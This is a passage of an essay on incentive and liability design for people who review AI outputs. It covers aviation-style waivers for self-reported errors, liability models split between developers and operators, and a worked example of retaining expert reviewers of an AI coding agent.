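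According to NASA, the violation must have been inadvertent, and the regulator must not have found the pilot guilty of another in the previous five years. Accidents and crimes don't qualify. Shackelford notes that some pilots nevertheless see the programme as a "get out of jail free" card. The line between inadvertent and deliberate violations can also be hard to draw, as AOPA, a pilots' association, discusses in *NASA's potentially complicating caveat*.

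An AI company could copy most of this. Suppose a reviewer realises that she approved a dangerous answer the day before. If reporting it would cost her $200, she may keep quiet. If reporting it cancels the penalty, she has more reason to speak up, and the company can withdraw the answer before it hurts anyone. The waiver also lowers *d*, the share of errors that bring a sanction, probably most for skilled people, who are more likely to notice their own mistakes. Some reviewers would report only the mistakes they expected the company to find anyway, but even those reports would save time. This doesn't show that such waivers keep skilled people, in aviation or elsewhere.

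### Who pays when the AI does harm

Placing liability on an organisation reduces *P* for the person who works there. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* argues that liability should sit with whoever can reduce the harm most cheaply, and that current rules get this wrong by leaving the person who approves the final step exposed to liability, but not the designer of the component that caused the error.

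*Advisory algorithms and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2022) models how to divide liability between an AI's maker and a human operator who overestimates the AI's accuracy. If the operator bears all the liability, the maker can sell a low-quality AI because the operator doesn't notice the risk. If the maker bears it all, the operator makes no effort to judge the case independently. Sharing the liability helps with both problems. A negligence rule, which makes the maker pay if the AI's quality falls below a set standard, generally does best, but courts need to be able to measure that quality.

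De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2025) find in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations* that making the operator liable is worthwhile only if it leads the operator to supervise the AI. Once the technology is accurate enough, supervision is no longer needed and liability should move to the developer. But operators also care about their reputations. Some may refuse to use an AI even if its developer would pay for any harm, because they expect to supervise it badly and take the blame.

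The best division of liability between hospital and developer can change with the AI's error rate, as a simplified example shows. Suppose each AI error that gets through does $10,000 of harm, and a hospital can catch 80 per cent of errors by spending $20 on each check. At an error rate of 1 per cent, a check prevents $80 of harm on average, so the hospital will check if it bears at least a quarter of the liability. At 0.5 per cent, it has to bear at least half. At 0.2 per cent, a check prevents only $16 of harm, which isn't worth $20, so the developer could bear the whole liability.

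The European Commission withdrew a proposed AI Liability Directive in February 2025, and Bauer notes that nothing has replaced it. De Chiara and colleagues say the directive would have presumed that AI operators were at fault for a broad range of damage. EU member states have until 9 December 2026 to adopt a revised Product Liability Directive, which makes producers of AI systems strictly liable.

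Both models represent the operator as a single decision-maker, so they don't separate a hospital from the radiologist it employs or allow anyone to resign. They can be used to study incentives to check, but not who stays. If the hospital pays for every mistake and never holds anyone responsible, it may keep a poor radiologist as easily as a good one, especially if the poor one is senior or popular. An employer that protects its staff from liability therefore still needs its own fair measure of their work.

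### One safety-review team

Suppose ten people at a company review actions by its AI coding agent and decide which are dangerous. Each judges 100 cases a month. Four are experts, who take the hard cases and get 8 per cent wrong. They would get 1 per cent of the easy cases wrong. The other six are novices, who take the easy cases and get 5 per cent wrong. They would get 25 per cent of the hard cases wrong. Together, the ten reviewers make 62 errors a month.

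Everyone earns $10,000 a month. The experts could earn $9,400 elsewhere and the novices $8,000. The company catches half of all errors, mistakes 2 per cent of correct judgements for errors, and docks $200 for each judgement it considers wrong. An expert can expect to lose $1,168 a month, which is more than the extra $600 she earns by staying, so she leaves. A novice can expect to lose $880, which is less than the extra $2,000 he earns, so he stays. If the company replaces all four experts with novices, the team will make 130 errors a month.

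Abolishing the penalties would keep the experts. But if two novices then started approving everything without reading it, and a fifth of the easy cases were dangerous, the team would make 92 errors. That is fewer than if the experts left, but more than the original 62.

The table shows some alternatives, assuming that experts notice half of their own errors in time to report them and that a second expert overturns 90 per cent of false findings and 10 per cent of true ones.

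| Change | Term it affects | Expert's expected penalties | Expert's surplus | Does she stay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $1,168 | $600 | No |
| A second expert reviews every finding | Mainly *f* | $757 | $600 | No |
| No penalty for errors reported first | *d* | $768 | $600 | No |
| Second expert and reporting together | *f* and *d* | $397 | $600 | Yes |
| A $75 penalty on hard cases | *P* | $438 | $600 | Yes |
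| $10 extra per hard case | *w* | $1,168 | $1,600 | Yes |

The adjustment for difficulty has to be about right. If the company cut the penalty on hard cases to $50, a novice who moved to them would expect to lose $700 a month instead of $880, so he would have a reason to ask for the cases he is worst at judging. The premium doesn't need to be as exact, since any amount between about $7 and $19 per case attracts experts and deters novices. At $10, the premium costs the company $4,000 a month and prevents the 68 extra errors that would occur if the experts left.

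Penalizing reviewers only after repeated faults would backfire here if the company used raw counts, because it finds fault with an expert 5.8 times a month and with a novice 4.4 times. The company should instead count how many planted errors each reviewer catches. If it gives everyone the same five planted errors each month and checks the results every four months, it can dismiss anyone who catches three or fewer of the 20 with little risk of punishing an honest reviewer.

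The right choice depends heavily on what the experts could earn elsewhere. If they could earn only $8,500, their surplus would be $1,500 and they would stay without any changes. If they could earn $9,900, no option in the table would be enough to keep them, but the company could combine the premium with a second opinion. Each expert would then have a surplus of $1,100, more than the $757 they would expect to lose in penalties.
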